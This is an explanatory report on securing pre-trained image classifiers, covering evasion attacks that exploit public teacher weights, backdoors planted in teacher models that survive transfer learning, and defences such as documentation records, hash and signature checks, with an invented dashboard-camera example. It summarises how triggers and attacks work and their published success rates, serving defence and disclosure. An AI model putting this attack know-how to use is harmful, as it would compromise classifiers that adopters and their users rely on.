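# Defences against backdoors in pre-trained models: documentation, source verification, input randomisation, weight modification and ensembles

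## Pre-trained models and the two attacks that reach their users

A pre-trained model is a neural network that someone has trained, usually on a very large dataset, and released for others to build on. This is now the usual way to build image classifiers. A firm that wants software to recognise its own staff or products rarely has a million labelled photographs, so it downloads a general model, keeps most of it, and trains the rest on the few pictures it has. This saves a great deal of money and time, but the finished classifier can inherit the downloaded model's weaknesses and anything that model's maker hid in it.

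Two attacks exploit that inheritance. In an evasion attack, an outsider studies an untampered model and finds a small change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. In a backdoor attack, somebody plants hidden behaviour in the model itself, which appears only when an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The attacks are easy to confuse because both end with a wrong label, but they require different things of the attacker, and a defence against one can be useless against the other.

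Some names for the parties will help. The developer trains and releases a model, and the adopter builds on it. The released model is the teacher, and the model that the adopter builds from it is the student. (Machine-learning researchers also use this pair of words for a student that imitates a teacher's outputs. The student meant here contains the teacher's actual weights, the numbers that training has set.)

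### How a student reuses its teacher

An image classifier is a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers from the layer below, then passes the result up. Layers near the input respond to lines and edges, layers further up respond to more complicated shapes, and the last layer produces one score per class. Only the last layer is tied to a particular list of classes, and most of the network is useful for any picture.

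Transfer learning takes advantage of that. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. If the teacher has N layers, the adopter copies the first N − 1 and adds a new last layer with one output for each class in the new task. The adopter then trains this student on the new dataset but keeps the first K layers frozen, so their weights stay exactly as the developer left them.

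The choice of K gives three forms of transfer learning. An adopter who sets K to N − 1 freezes every copied layer and trains only the new last layer, which takes little compute and suits a task close to the teacher's. A smaller K lets some of the copied layers change, which helps when the new task is less similar and there is more data. With K at zero, the adopter trains every layer, using the teacher's weights only as a starting point. Training some or all of the copied layers further is called fine-tuning.

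The main reason to build on a pre-trained model is that it reduces the data an adopter needs. Google's InceptionV3, which many adopters have used as a teacher, took two weeks to train on eight graphics processors and used about 1.28 million labelled images. Wang and colleagues built a classifier for 65 faces with only 10 images per person. Their teacher was VGG-Face, a 16-layer model that had learned to recognise 2,622 other people from 2.6 million images. The student reached 93.47% accuracy. The same architecture, trained on the same pictures from random weights, did little better than guessing, which would be right about once in 65 tries.

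The best choice of layers to train depends on the task. With 90 training images per person, the face student reached 98.55% accuracy when only the last layer was trained and 75.85% when all layers were. A student that classifies 102 kinds of flower, built from a general-purpose teacher, reached 43.63% with only the last layer trained and 95.59% with all of them. For traffic signs, the best result, 96.16%, came from freezing the first 10 of 16 layers.

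Adopters with little data have less choice than these figures suggest. When Wang and colleagues cut the face dataset to 50 images per person, training only the last layer still gave 97.69% accuracy, but freezing two fewer layers reduced it to 19.1%. This is a problem for security because student models with only a new last layer are the most exposed to evasion.

The form of transfer learning that needs the least training, with a frozen teacher and something small on top, is still in common use with models newer than those of 2018. Adopters now commonly start from an encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into a list of numbers (features) for a classifier to use. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, describe encoders such as CLIP and DINO as the bedrock of many industrial applications, often with no fine-tuning.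 *Dithering Defense* (2026) puts light linear classifiers on top of DINOv2, a newer version of DINO. It also studies PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures and contains a frozen encoder called SigLIP. Hardening that encoder by further training would require retraining the whole of PaliGemma.

### Measuring an attack

Research in this field relies mainly on two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary images that a model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model classifies as the attacker wants. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) define both for backdoors in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a review of the early literature, and the same measures apply to evasion. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts one chosen wrong class, for instance by identifying a stranger as a particular employee,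 while a non-targeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class.

Neither number means much alone, because a defence could stop every targeted attack by ruining the classifier's accuracy. Less severe losses do occur. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, cite Gen-AF, a 2024 method for hardening a student against evasion, which raised accuracy on attacked images from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the adopter expects an attack.

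Non-targeted results also need a baseline, since classifiers make mistakes even without an attack, and make more of them on noisy pictures. A targeted rate can be misleading because it depends on the number of classes. Hitting one chosen class out of 102 is hard, but if there are only two classes, any mistake hits the target.

### Evasion: an honest teacher that anyone can read

The attack of Wang and colleagues starts from a simple property of layered networks, namely that each layer sees only what the layer below passes up to it. Write $T_K(x)$ for the numbers that the teacher produces at layer K when given an image $x$. These numbers are the image's internal representation at that layer. A student that froze the first K layers computes

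$$S(x) = g(T_K(x)),$$

where $g$ stands for all the layers above K, which the adopter trained privately. Now suppose that an attacker alters a picture of one person, giving $x'$, until its representation matches that of a picture $t$ of somebody else, so that $T_K(x') = T_K(t)$. Then $S(x') = S(t)$, whatever $g$ may be. The private layers cannot tell the two pictures apart, because by the time anything reaches them there is no difference left. More training of $g$ on the adopter's own data does not help.

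The attacker therefore needs the teacher's weights and some idea of which layers the adopter froze, both of which are often public. The attacker does not need the student's own weights or training data, or the thousands of trial images that many other attacks on hidden models require. The attacker must also know which teacher to study, which a few queries can sometimes reveal. The later discussion of moving a student's weights away from its teacher's covers this problem.

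An attacker cannot achieve a perfect match in practice, because the altered image must still look like the original. Wang and colleagues limited the change using a measure of visible distortion that runs from 0 (identical images) to 1. They set limits between 0.001 and 0.01 and judged the changes unnoticeable by eye. For the targeted attack, they drew 1,000 random pairs of source and target images for each of four student models, and for the non-targeted attack, 1,000 random source images. None of the student models had any defence.

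| Student | Layers the adopter trained | Clean accuracy | Targeted success | Non-targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 65 people | last only | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises, 1,000 people | last only | 88.27% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, 43 types | last 6 of 16 | 96.16% | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers, 102 kinds | all | 95.59% | 1.1% | 37.25% |

In the targeted column, the attack does worse the more an adopter retrains. There are only four students, and they also differ in task, teacher and how much distortion the attacker was allowed (the flower attack had a tighter cap than the traffic-sign one). A further test makes the explanation more convincing. Wang and colleagues tried imitating the target at each layer of the traffic-sign teacher in turn, and success peaked at the tenth layer, the last frozen one, and fell off on both sides, as the argument about $g$ predicts.

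The non-targeted results are less reassuring. Retraining six layers of the traffic-sign model cut the targeted attack's success rate by more than half relative to the face and iris students, but barely changed the non-targeted rate. The perfect non-targeted score on irises is a partial exception, because that model was so sensitive to noise that almost any disturbance changed its prediction.

Wang and colleagues then followed public tutorials, assuming that many adopters do the same. Google Cloud ML's tutorial used InceptionV3 to classify five kinds of flower and trained only the last layer by default. The attack on the resulting student model succeeded 96.5% of the time. With PyTorch's tutorial, which classifies ants and bees, the attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when only the last layer was trained. The tutorial for Microsoft's CNTK toolkit trained all layers by default but offered last-layer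 training as an option, and the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time against a student trained that way. The researchers shared these findings with all three companies before publishing.

The PyTorch tutorial also allowed all layers to be trained, but this barely helped, and 87.4% of attacks still succeeded. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the tutorial's light training, 25 passes through the data at a very low learning rate, which left the weights close to the teacher's. That seems right, and it means that fine-tuning every layer is not enough for an adopter to claim safety, because how far the weights moved matters more than how many layers were free to move. The fairer comparison for the 87.4% is the flower student's 37.25%, not its 1.1%, because the tutorial's model has only two classes, ants and bees, so a targeted attack is the same as a non-targeted one.

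These results all date from 2018, and later work has mostly reduced what the attacker has to know. The attack in *Headless Horseman* (2020) needs no target image from the student's task. The attacker knows the encoder but not which classes the student sorts into, or how many there are. On a ten-class set of everyday images, the attack raised the student's error rate from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.38%, so the attack itself contributed about half of the increase, which is still a lot given how little the attacker knows.

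The largest test so far is in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* ("backbone" is another word for encoder). Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 students from 21 public encoders and made roughly 20,000 comparisons, each time preparing an attack on one student and trying it on another that shared its encoder. Students with only their last layers trained were by far the easiest to fool, nearly as easy as if the attacker had a full copy of the student. Training all the weights made these attacks much weaker. The pattern in the 2018 table therefore holds in a far larger sample and with newer architectures.

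Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an untargeted attack that uses only the public encoder, and report that it worked well whichever layers the adopter had trained. If so, full fine-tuning protects against some evasion attacks much better than against others. One of their main results is that attacks through the encoder beat strong attacks that query the student, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because they allowed the query-based attacks only 10 queries per image. By their own account, such methods normally use between 1,000 and 100,000. Their comparison with an attacker who has a full copy of the student does not have this problem.

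The danger extends beyond classification. Silva and colleagues attacked CLIP and similar encoders without targeting any one task and found that the damage carried over to captioning, image search, segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object) and depth estimation. Lei and colleagues start by assuming an attacker who uses a public encoder to prepare non-targeted changes that fool student models on many tasks, even after fine-tuning. In all of these studies, the developer's only part in the attack was publishing the model.

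### Backdoors: a teacher that someone has altered

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) makes the opposite assumption, that the attacker trains the teacher or at least controls its training. This attacker can change the data, the settings or the weights at will. The model only has to score well on whatever ordinary images the adopter tests it with, so that the adopter doesn't reject it, and misbehave when the trigger appears.

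Their main example was a classifier for US traffic signs, with a trigger about the size of a sticky note on the sign. A version without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean signs. Three backdoored versions, each with a different sticker as its trigger, averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% on clean signs, but classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with the trigger sticker as speed-limit signs. The researchers also put a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign and photographed it. A backdoored model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

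That shows a backdoor working in the model where the attacker put it, but adopters worry about whether it reaches a student. Gu and colleagues tested this by playing an adopter who downloads the US model and wants to classify Swedish signs. The adopter freezes the convolutional layers (those that pick out visual features), replaces the three layers above them, and trains the new layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. For comparison, the researchers built a second Swedish student in the same way from a US teacher without the backdoor.

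The student whose teacher had no backdoor scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on signs with the sticker. The student whose teacher had a backdoor scored 74.9% and 61.6%, so the backdoor had passed to the student. An adopter who compared the two students on clean images would have preferred the backdoored one, which scored 2.2 percentage points higher.

With the backdoored teacher, the sticker lowered the student's accuracy by 13.3 points. The backdoor accounts for only about 11 of those points, because the sticker also lowered the honest student's accuracy by 2.5 points just by covering part of the sign. A US model with a backdoor meant to scramble signs in the same way scored 1.3% on stickered signs, so much of the harm was lost in the transfer to the Swedish model. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from a stronger variant, in which the attacker amplified the backdoor inside the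 teacher. The Swedish student then scored 45.1% on stickered signs, some 25 points below the honest student, but its accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, which an attentive user might have noticed.

In the Swedish result, the sticker made the student wrong more often but did not steer it to a class the attacker had chosen. Gao and colleagues note of another early attack of this type that someone who plants a backdoor in a teacher does not know which classes the eventual student will have, and so cannot easily target one of them. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2017, because *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) reports that a student can inherit a planted backdoor from a vision encoder through benign fine-tuning, and measures the attack's success with targeted metrics. The question of how much fine-tuning a backdoor can survive comes up again with removal methods.

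### Telling the two apart

The cleanest difference is in what each attacker does to the teacher. An evasion attacker reads its weights. A backdoor attacker writes them.

The two attacks differ in who has been dishonest. In evasion, the developer and the adopter have both acted in good faith, and the attacker is a third party who downloaded the same file as everybody else. In a backdoor attack, someone in the supply chain has cheated, possibly but not necessarily the developer. Gao and colleagues describe attackers who alter a popular, clean teacher model and recirculate the altered copy. Gu and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe evasion as exploiting "bugs in non-malicious models", while their own attack introduces a new flaw.

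The two attacks also alter images differently. An evasion attacker usually computes a new change for each picture, faint enough that people overlook it, and the form of that change depends on the model's weights. A backdoor attacker can choose any trigger, including a plainly visible one such as a sticker or a pair of glasses, and the same trigger works on many pictures. A reusable pattern does not by itself prove tampering, however, because researchers have also found universal perturbations, single patterns that fool an untampered model on many different images. Gao and colleagues call such a pattern a "ghost" backdoor. Its designer can only use patterns the model is already weak to, and it usually succeeds less often than a planted trigger, especially when the attacker wants one particular class.

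Ordinary testing reveals neither attack. The face student in the evasion experiments was 98.55% accurate on ordinary pictures, and the backdoored Swedish student outperformed its clean counterpart.

A signature can protect adopters from a backdoored copy of a model, but not from evasion. Suppose a developer trains a teacher honestly, publishes it and signs the file. An adopter who checks the signature can tell whether anyone has since swapped the file for a backdoored copy, which is why Gu and colleagues recommended signatures. An attacker attempting evasion, however, works from the same genuine file, and the signature may even help by confirming that these are the weights the adopter used. Every success rate in the table above came from an honestly trained teacher, so signing those teachers would not have changed the results.

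Suppose a developer plants a backdoor in a teacher, keeps the weights private, and has adopters build their students through its own service. Adopters are safer from evasion attacks than they would be with a public teacher, because outsiders cannot use the weights to prepare them. But anyone who knows the trigger can still use the backdoor, and independent researchers cannot examine the model to find it.

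Keeping the teacher secret gives only limited protection against evasion. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker could obtain a proprietary teacher by posing as a customer. An attacker could also prepare the attack on a public encoder and hope that it works on the secret one. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tested this kind of transfer on detectors of AI-generated images. Attacks prepared on either of two encoders, CLIP and Swin, succeeded about 56% of the time against detectors built on the other. They succeeded only 8 to 10% of the time against detectors built on DINOv2, yet attacks prepared on DINOv2 succeeded 31% of the time against detectors built on CLIP and 28% against those built on Swin. Unpublished weights therefore make evasion harder, but how much harder is difficult to know in advance because it depends on how closely the secret teacher resembles a public encoder.

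### Which defence answers which attack

An adopter who starts from somebody else's model has five broad kinds of defence, which do not all address the same attack. In 2018, Wang and colleagues proposed three of the techniques below together: randomising the input, adding distance between the student's neurons and the teacher's, and combining several students. They designed these to counter their own evasion attack, in which the teacher is public and has not been tampered with, and they tested none of them on a planted backdoor. The techniques may also work against backdoors, but this would need to be tested. Changing the weights appears twice in the table because the term covers two methods with different aims.

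| Defence | What it involves | Attack it was designed for |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The developer records how the model came about and from which data and earlier models | Neither in particular; it helps adopters judge their exposure to both |
| Source verification | The adopter checks who released the file and whether anyone has altered it | Backdoor |
| Input randomisation | The adopter drops random pixels before the student classifies the image | Evasion |
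| Weight modification, by added neuron distance | The adopter retrains the student so that its internal representations differ from the teacher's | Evasion |
| Weight modification, by backdoor removal | The adopter retrains or prunes the model to erase hidden behaviour | Backdoor |
| Ensembles | Several students, each from a different teacher, vote on the answer | Evasion |

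## What a model developer should document

Documentation is a developer's own account of a model, covering which teacher model it came from, what data it was trained on and how it performed under attack. An adopter cannot rely on this account alone, because a developer who has planted a backdoor will leave it out, and an honest developer may not know that someone earlier in the supply chain planted one. Proof has to come from something the adopter can check, such as a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents.

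The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, includes the author's digital signature among the items that a record of an AI system should contain. The signature shows who wrote the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. The author may not even have built the model, which is why the Working Group lists a record's author and a model's producer as separate items.

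A developer's claims are still worth having, because most developers are not attackers. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has studied exchanges of models and datasets between several parties, and considers them a particular source of security problems. When someone discovers that a popular teacher model is compromised, adopters in these exchanges often cannot tell whether any of their own products contain it. An honest written record solves that problem, and even a dishonest one gives the adopter specific statements to test.

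### The fields and the decisions they inform

The most useful entry identifies the exact teacher model by name, version and file hash. With these details, an adopter can tell whether a warning about a compromised model applies to their own. The name alone is not enough, because attackers can distribute altered copies of a popular model under the same name.

The record should include hashes of both the student and the teacher. Any training changes the file and gives it an entirely different hash, so nobody can work out the teacher's hash from the student's. Converting a file to another format also changes its hash, even if the weights stay the same, so the adopter should compute the teacher's hash on the file as it arrived.

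The developer should also record the site and account the model was downloaded from, and the date. If an intruder replaces a model on one website for a week, adopters who kept no hash can use this record to check whether they might have downloaded the replacement. Codes of practice offer little guidance on this stage of distribution. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) probably does not cover organisations that offer or sell models without helping to develop or deploy them, which seems to include sites that only host other people's files.

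The developer should record what the training data was, where it came from and when it was collected. These details help determine whether a report of poisoned data (data doctored to corrupt models trained on it) affects the model. The developer should not put this off because, according to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, people usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. For data from public sources, the recommended minimum is the source, such as a page's web address, and the date and time of collection. The date matters because doctoring a page does not affect copies made earlier.

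The record should also state which layers the developer froze and how the rest were trained. An adopter can use this to judge how much of a compromised teacher remains unchanged in the student and how exposed the student is to evasion. In the 2018 experiments of Wang and colleagues, that exposure was far worse for students with only a new last layer. "All layers trained" is too vague, because very light training, as in the PyTorch tutorial, leaves the student almost as exposed. The record should therefore include the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, which also let the adopter rebuild the student later if the teacher has to be replaced.

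For each security test, a developer should document the attack, what the attacker knew, how large a change to the image the testers allowed, how many images they tried, what share of the attacks succeeded, and the model's accuracy on clean images. An adopter needs these details to decide which tests to repeat and whether the model needs more protection before release, and an entry such as "robustness: tested" doesn't provide them. The developer should also list tests that nobody ran, because an adopter may otherwise assume the model passed them.

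The developer should list the defences already applied, so that the adopter can choose what to add. The developer should also state whether the testers knew about the defence when they attacked the defended model, since success against an attacker who is unaware of a defence is weak evidence that it will stop one who knows about it. An adopter who retrains the defended layers has to test them again.

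Known weaknesses help people decide where not to use a model. ETSI's standard requires developers to tell the organisations that run their models about any security threat the developers cannot resolve. Evasion through a public encoder seems to be such a threat, because the developer cannot stop strangers from reading weights that anyone can download, but it can warn adopters about the problem.

The last field is a contact for security reports. A researcher who finds a backdoor needs to reach the developer, who then needs to reach the adopters. Reaching adopters is harder when anybody can download the model anonymously. A public list of security notices that adopters can subscribe to would serve both purposes reasonably well.

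An adopter who releases a student model or supplies it to customers should keep the same record for it. ETSI counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer, so the adopter has a developer's duties towards the next user.

### What the main instruments require

The model card, the oldest widely used format, is a short document for human readers that Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It covers a model's version, intended use, training data, evaluation results and limitations, and gives an address for questions. The proposal focused mainly on whether a model works equally well for different groups of people. A card can include security information, but the original outline doesn't list the teacher's hash or the result of an evasion test.

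A bill of materials is closer to what an adopter needs. For ordinary software, it is a machine-readable list of components that a firm can use to find which of its products contain a faulty component. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, describes the machine-learning version as an inventory of models, datasets, parameters and training configurations. In one of the guide's scenarios, a firm takes an openly available classifier and trains it further to detect fraudulent transactions. The adopters in this report are in the same position, except that their models work with images.

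Two file formats are in common use, SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX version 3.0, released in 2024, added dedicated sections for AI models and datasets. CycloneDX comes from the security foundation OWASP, which published its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML BOM* in March 2026. A format provides fields for information but does not determine which ones a developer should fill in.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group issued guidance on what developers should document. It lists 50 elements in seven groups: the record itself, the whole system, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. Thirteen of the elements describe models and ten describe datasets. All 50 are voluntary and supplement an ordinary software bill of materials.

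Most of the fields above have a place in that list, but its coverage of the teacher is weak. The predecessor model appears only as an example of what a developer might put in the free-text description of the model, although a separate element lets a developer record that one component derives largely from another. The separate element is much better for an adopter with hundreds of models, because software can follow a stated link between components more reliably than it can find a name in a paragraph. No element specifically covers frozen layers, but "fine tuning stages" and the model's training settings appear among the examples.

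Hashes are a fairly recent addition to official minimum lists. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency published in July with agencies from many other countries, sets out the general list for all software. According to ASD's ACSC (2026), its Australian co-publisher, a component's hash and the algorithm used to compute it were both added after the 2021 version.

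The UK government's voluntary code dates from January 2025. ETSI copied its documentation provisions almost word for word into a technical specification in April 2025 and then into the full European standard it adopted in December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

In both texts, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Developers shall keep an audit trail, document where public training data came from and release hashes of the components they make available. They should, but need not, pass the documentation on to the organisations that use the model and share the results of security tests. A developer could therefore comply while keeping the most informative parts of the record to itself, although the requirement to report unresolved threats limits this somewhat.

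The organisation adopting a model also has responsibilities. If it chooses a poorly documented model, it has to justify the choice in writing, for example by showing that no other supplier existed, and then assess the risk and put compensating controls in place. It must also repeat the evaluations on any released model it intends to use, which is the only requirement here that makes the adopter check the developer's performance claims.

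The EU's AI Act, unlike the rest, is law. Providers of systems that it classes as high-risk must draw up technical documentation before putting them on the market. The documentation must describe any "recourse to pre-trained systems or tools provided by third parties" and how the provider used, integrated or modified them. That wording covers a teacher model well, and a proper description of the modifications would include which layers changed.

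However, the duty falls on the provider of the finished system, not directly on the teacher's developer. The Act requires component suppliers to agree in writing to give high-risk providers the information they need, but it exempts free and open-source components unless they are general-purpose AI models. Someone who releases a specialised image encoder under an open licence may therefore have no such obligation to its adopters. The EU's Digital Omnibus has also delayed the high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

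| What to record | G7 elements | ETSI standard | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Predecessor as an example; derivation link | Inventory of assets and their dependencies | Third-party pre-trained systems and the provider's changes to them |
| File hash | Yes | Required | Not listed |
| Download source | No element of its own | Not listed | Not listed |
| Training data | Ten elements, including provenance | Origin of public data required | Origin, selection and labelling |
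| Frozen layers and settings | Training settings and stages as examples | Not listed | Training methods |
| Security tests | Security metrics | Testing required, sharing results recommended | Test reports and robustness metrics |
| Defences | Security controls | Guardrails recommended | Cybersecurity measures |
| Known weaknesses | Limitations; link to vulnerability databases | Unresolved threats required | Limitations and foreseeable risks |
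| Contact | Link to the producer's security contact file | Vulnerability disclosure policy required | Provider's name |

The download source is the obvious omission, and an adopter can record it with almost no effort. A package identifier in a G7 record may reveal where a file came from, but an adopter should not rely on that.

### How complete the records are

Public model cards fall well short of these lists. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least. The limitations and evaluation sections are where an adopter would look for known weaknesses and security tests.

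This measures only whether a section has any content, so an evaluation section that reports nothing but clean accuracy counts as filled, even though it contains no information about either attack. The figures also predate all the 2025 and 2026 instruments above. Those may have improved documentation since, but a voluntary list alone gives volunteers who upload models little reason to do more. Liang and colleagues found a possible incentive. They added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and saw a moderate association with more weekly downloads.

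A machine-readable record can similarly contain every minimum element and still not let anyone identify the teacher. Under the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's guidance, an author who does not have the model file should enter its hash as unknown, and do the same for a version number that the producer never supplied. This is the right rule because a guess would be worse, but adopters should check how many entries are marked "unknown" before relying on a complete record.

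### A record for a traffic-sign student

Suppose a firm makes a dashboard camera that reads road signs. Its classifier is a student model derived from a public teacher model. The names and figures in this record are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Student | SignReader 1.3; file hash begins 91ab |
| Teacher | RoadBase 2.1; hash of the file as downloaded begins 7c1e |
| Download source | Public model-sharing site, developer's own account, 14 March 2026 |
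| Teacher's training data | By its developer's account, 1.2 million web photographs from 2025; addresses and dates held by the developer |
| Student's training data | 39,000 photographs of 43 sign types from the firm's own cars, 2025 |
| Layers and settings | First 10 of 16 layers frozen, the other 6 trained for 50 passes; learning rate, software versions and random seed on file |
| Tests | Clean accuracy 96% on 5,000 unseen photographs. Targeted evasion using the teacher's weights: 41% success on 1,000 image pairs. Backdoor tests: none |
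| Defences | None |
| Known weaknesses | Evasion through the public teacher; poor accuracy at night |
| Contact | The firm's security address; the firm subscribes to RoadBase notices |

In June, RoadBase's developer announces that an intruder controlled its account from 10 to 17 March and replaced version 2.1 with a copy containing a backdoor. The announcement gives the altered file's hash, which begins 7c1e.

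The firm compares the full hash with its record and finds a match. If it had recorded only "RoadBase 2.1", it could not have told the altered copy from the genuine one. The download date would have raised a strong suspicion but would not have confirmed it. If the firm has built other student models, it can search their records for the same teacher hash and find every affected product in minutes.

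The firm then has to decide how urgent the matter is. Ten of the sixteen layers are as the intruder left them, so it should presume that the backdoor may still work. The 96% clean accuracy doesn't rule this out, since the backdoored Swedish student model also did well on clean signs. According to the record, nobody ran any backdoor tests, so the firm has no evidence that the backdoor has stopped working. It should withdraw the model, or at least stop relying on it for anything important.

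The remaining entries speed up the repair. The firm downloads the genuine teacher, checks its hash, and trains a new student on the same photographs with the same settings. It already has a benchmark for clean accuracy, so if the new student scores 80%, the firm knows something has gone wrong in the rebuild. It also sends customers the hash of SignReader 1.3 so they can search their own systems for that version.

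If the developer had instead discovered poisoned images in its own training data, the genuine file would be the compromised one. Its hash would match, and a signature would confirm that it came from the developer. Only the list of data sources would help, and the developer would have to consult it because the firm never had a copy.

If RoadBase's developer had planted the backdoor deliberately, the part of the record about the teacher model would contain whatever the developer wanted adopters to believe. The firm's own entries (the hash, the date, the frozen layers) would still be accurate, but the record would be useful only after somebody else exposed the backdoor.

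All three cases depend on an outside discovery. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group concedes that a bill of materials is not enough by itself and that organisations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security notices. The dashboard-camera firm learned of the problem because it subscribed to the developer's notices.

### Whether naming the teacher helps an attacker

SignReader's record would also considerably help anyone planning an evasion attack. It gives the two facts that Wang and colleagues' attack depends on, the teacher's exact version and the number of frozen layers, and adds that a targeted attack succeeds 41% of the time. Without this information, an attacker might prepare the attack on the wrong encoder and would then sometimes do far worse, as in the tests on detectors of AI-generated images. Documentation that helps defend against backdoors may therefore make evasion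 somewhat easier.

One reply is to restrict who sees the full record. The firm's own engineers, business customers, auditors and regulators need it, but the system can work without the public seeing it. In the June scenario, someone with the record had to be watching for warnings, but nobody outside the firm had to know the teacher's name. Existing rules mostly fit this arrangement. ETSI recommends sharing documentation with the downstream organisations that run the model or look after its data, and the AI Act's technical documentation is for the authorities. A firm could publish the student's hash and limitations, along with a security contact, and supply the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

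A document disclosed only to customers will not stay private for long if there are hundreds of them, and an attacker can become a customer, as Wang and colleagues noted of proprietary teachers. Restricted disclosure also means that if a teacher turns out to be compromised and the firm misses the warning, no independent researcher will be able to point out that SignReader contains that teacher.

The other reply is that secrecy gives little protection, because attackers can often identify the teacher themselves. The number of popular encoders is limited, and a few queries can sometimes identify the right one (these methods are discussed again under training history). Hiding the number of frozen layers may not help much either, since an attacker can try the likely values, and the untargeted attack of Arakelyan and colleagues does not depend on it.

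This second reply is convincing as a rule for testing. A firm that measures its exposure to evasion should assume the attacker knows the teacher, because otherwise the result depends on a secret the firm may not be able to keep. But the reply is a weaker argument for publishing the teacher's name. Even if attackers can often find it out, doing so may take time and queries, which the firm might notice or limit, and some attackers will give up.

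Whether to name the teacher publicly depends mainly on how the firm distributes the student. If the firm publishes the student's weights, anyone can compare them with those of well-known teachers, and frozen layers will match exactly. Omitting the name would hide very little from an attacker and deprive honest adopters of the entry they need most. If the student runs only on the firm's own servers, leaving the teacher and the frozen layers off the public page is a reasonable precaution. The dashboard camera is an intermediate case, because a determined attacker can buy one and try to extract the file. None of these cases justifies leaving the teacher out of the firm's internal record.

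## Checking that a file is the model its developer released

A firm that records the hash of its teacher model can later prove which file it received, but not that the developer released that file. In the dashboard-camera example, the firm recorded the hash of a copy that an intruder had already altered. It needed to check that the file was the one the developer released in March, before building anything on it.

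The check must establish both integrity, meaning that the file has not changed since somebody took its fingerprint, and authenticity, meaning that the developer named on the page really released it. Integrity alone offers little protection, because an impostor's model can arrive exactly as the impostor uploaded it. A file with both properties can still contain a backdoor that was present in the developer's release.

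### Publishing and comparing a hash

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash.

The developer publishes a hash of the finished file. The adopter downloads the file, computes its hash with the same function, and compares the two hashes in full. Comparing only the first few characters is a mistake, because an attacker can keep making trivial changes to an altered model until the start of its hash matches.

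A matching hash shows that the file is the one the published hash was computed from, so the check is only as reliable as the source of that hash. An attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash, and the two will still match. A hash on the same page does detect a corrupted download, or an attack on a separate server that holds only the weights. To detect an attacker who controls the page, the adopter needs a hash from somewhere the attacker would have to break into separately, such as the developer's own website.

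In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined how files could be checked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pre-trained models, with 39 on offer. The Zoo was a wiki that linked to a short description page for each model, with fields for a download address and a hash made with SHA-1, an older function. The weights were usually stored on another server. Caffe's download script compared the file's hash with the listed one, but 22 of the linked pages listed no hash. The hash listed for the Network in Network model did not match its file. That model's page had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch.

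Gu and colleagues guessed that the author had updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash. Because nobody had mentioned the mismatch, they still concluded that tampering would probably go unnoticed. One model is weak evidence for that, and some users may have noticed without commenting. But even an innocent mismatch is a problem, because people who see wrong hashes on genuine files learn to ignore them. Correct hashes also wouldn't have stopped somebody from editing the wiki to link to a backdoored model and list that model's hash. Scripts converted the Zoo's models for use in six other machine-learning frameworks, so a single substituted model could have spread widely.

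Hugging Face has fixed some of this. It keeps each model in a Git repository, which stores every version of the model's files and identifies each version, or commit, by a hash that depends on the contents, so every version has a fingerprint. Outsiders could edit the Zoo's wiki, but they cannot edit another account's pages on Hugging Face. However, the fingerprint comes from the same site as the file, so it offers no protection if an attacker takes over the account. Adopters also get the latest version of a model unless they ask for a particular one, so the files they download under the same name can change from one day to the next.

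### How a signature covers a whole model

A digital signature ties a hash to whoever signed it. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it.

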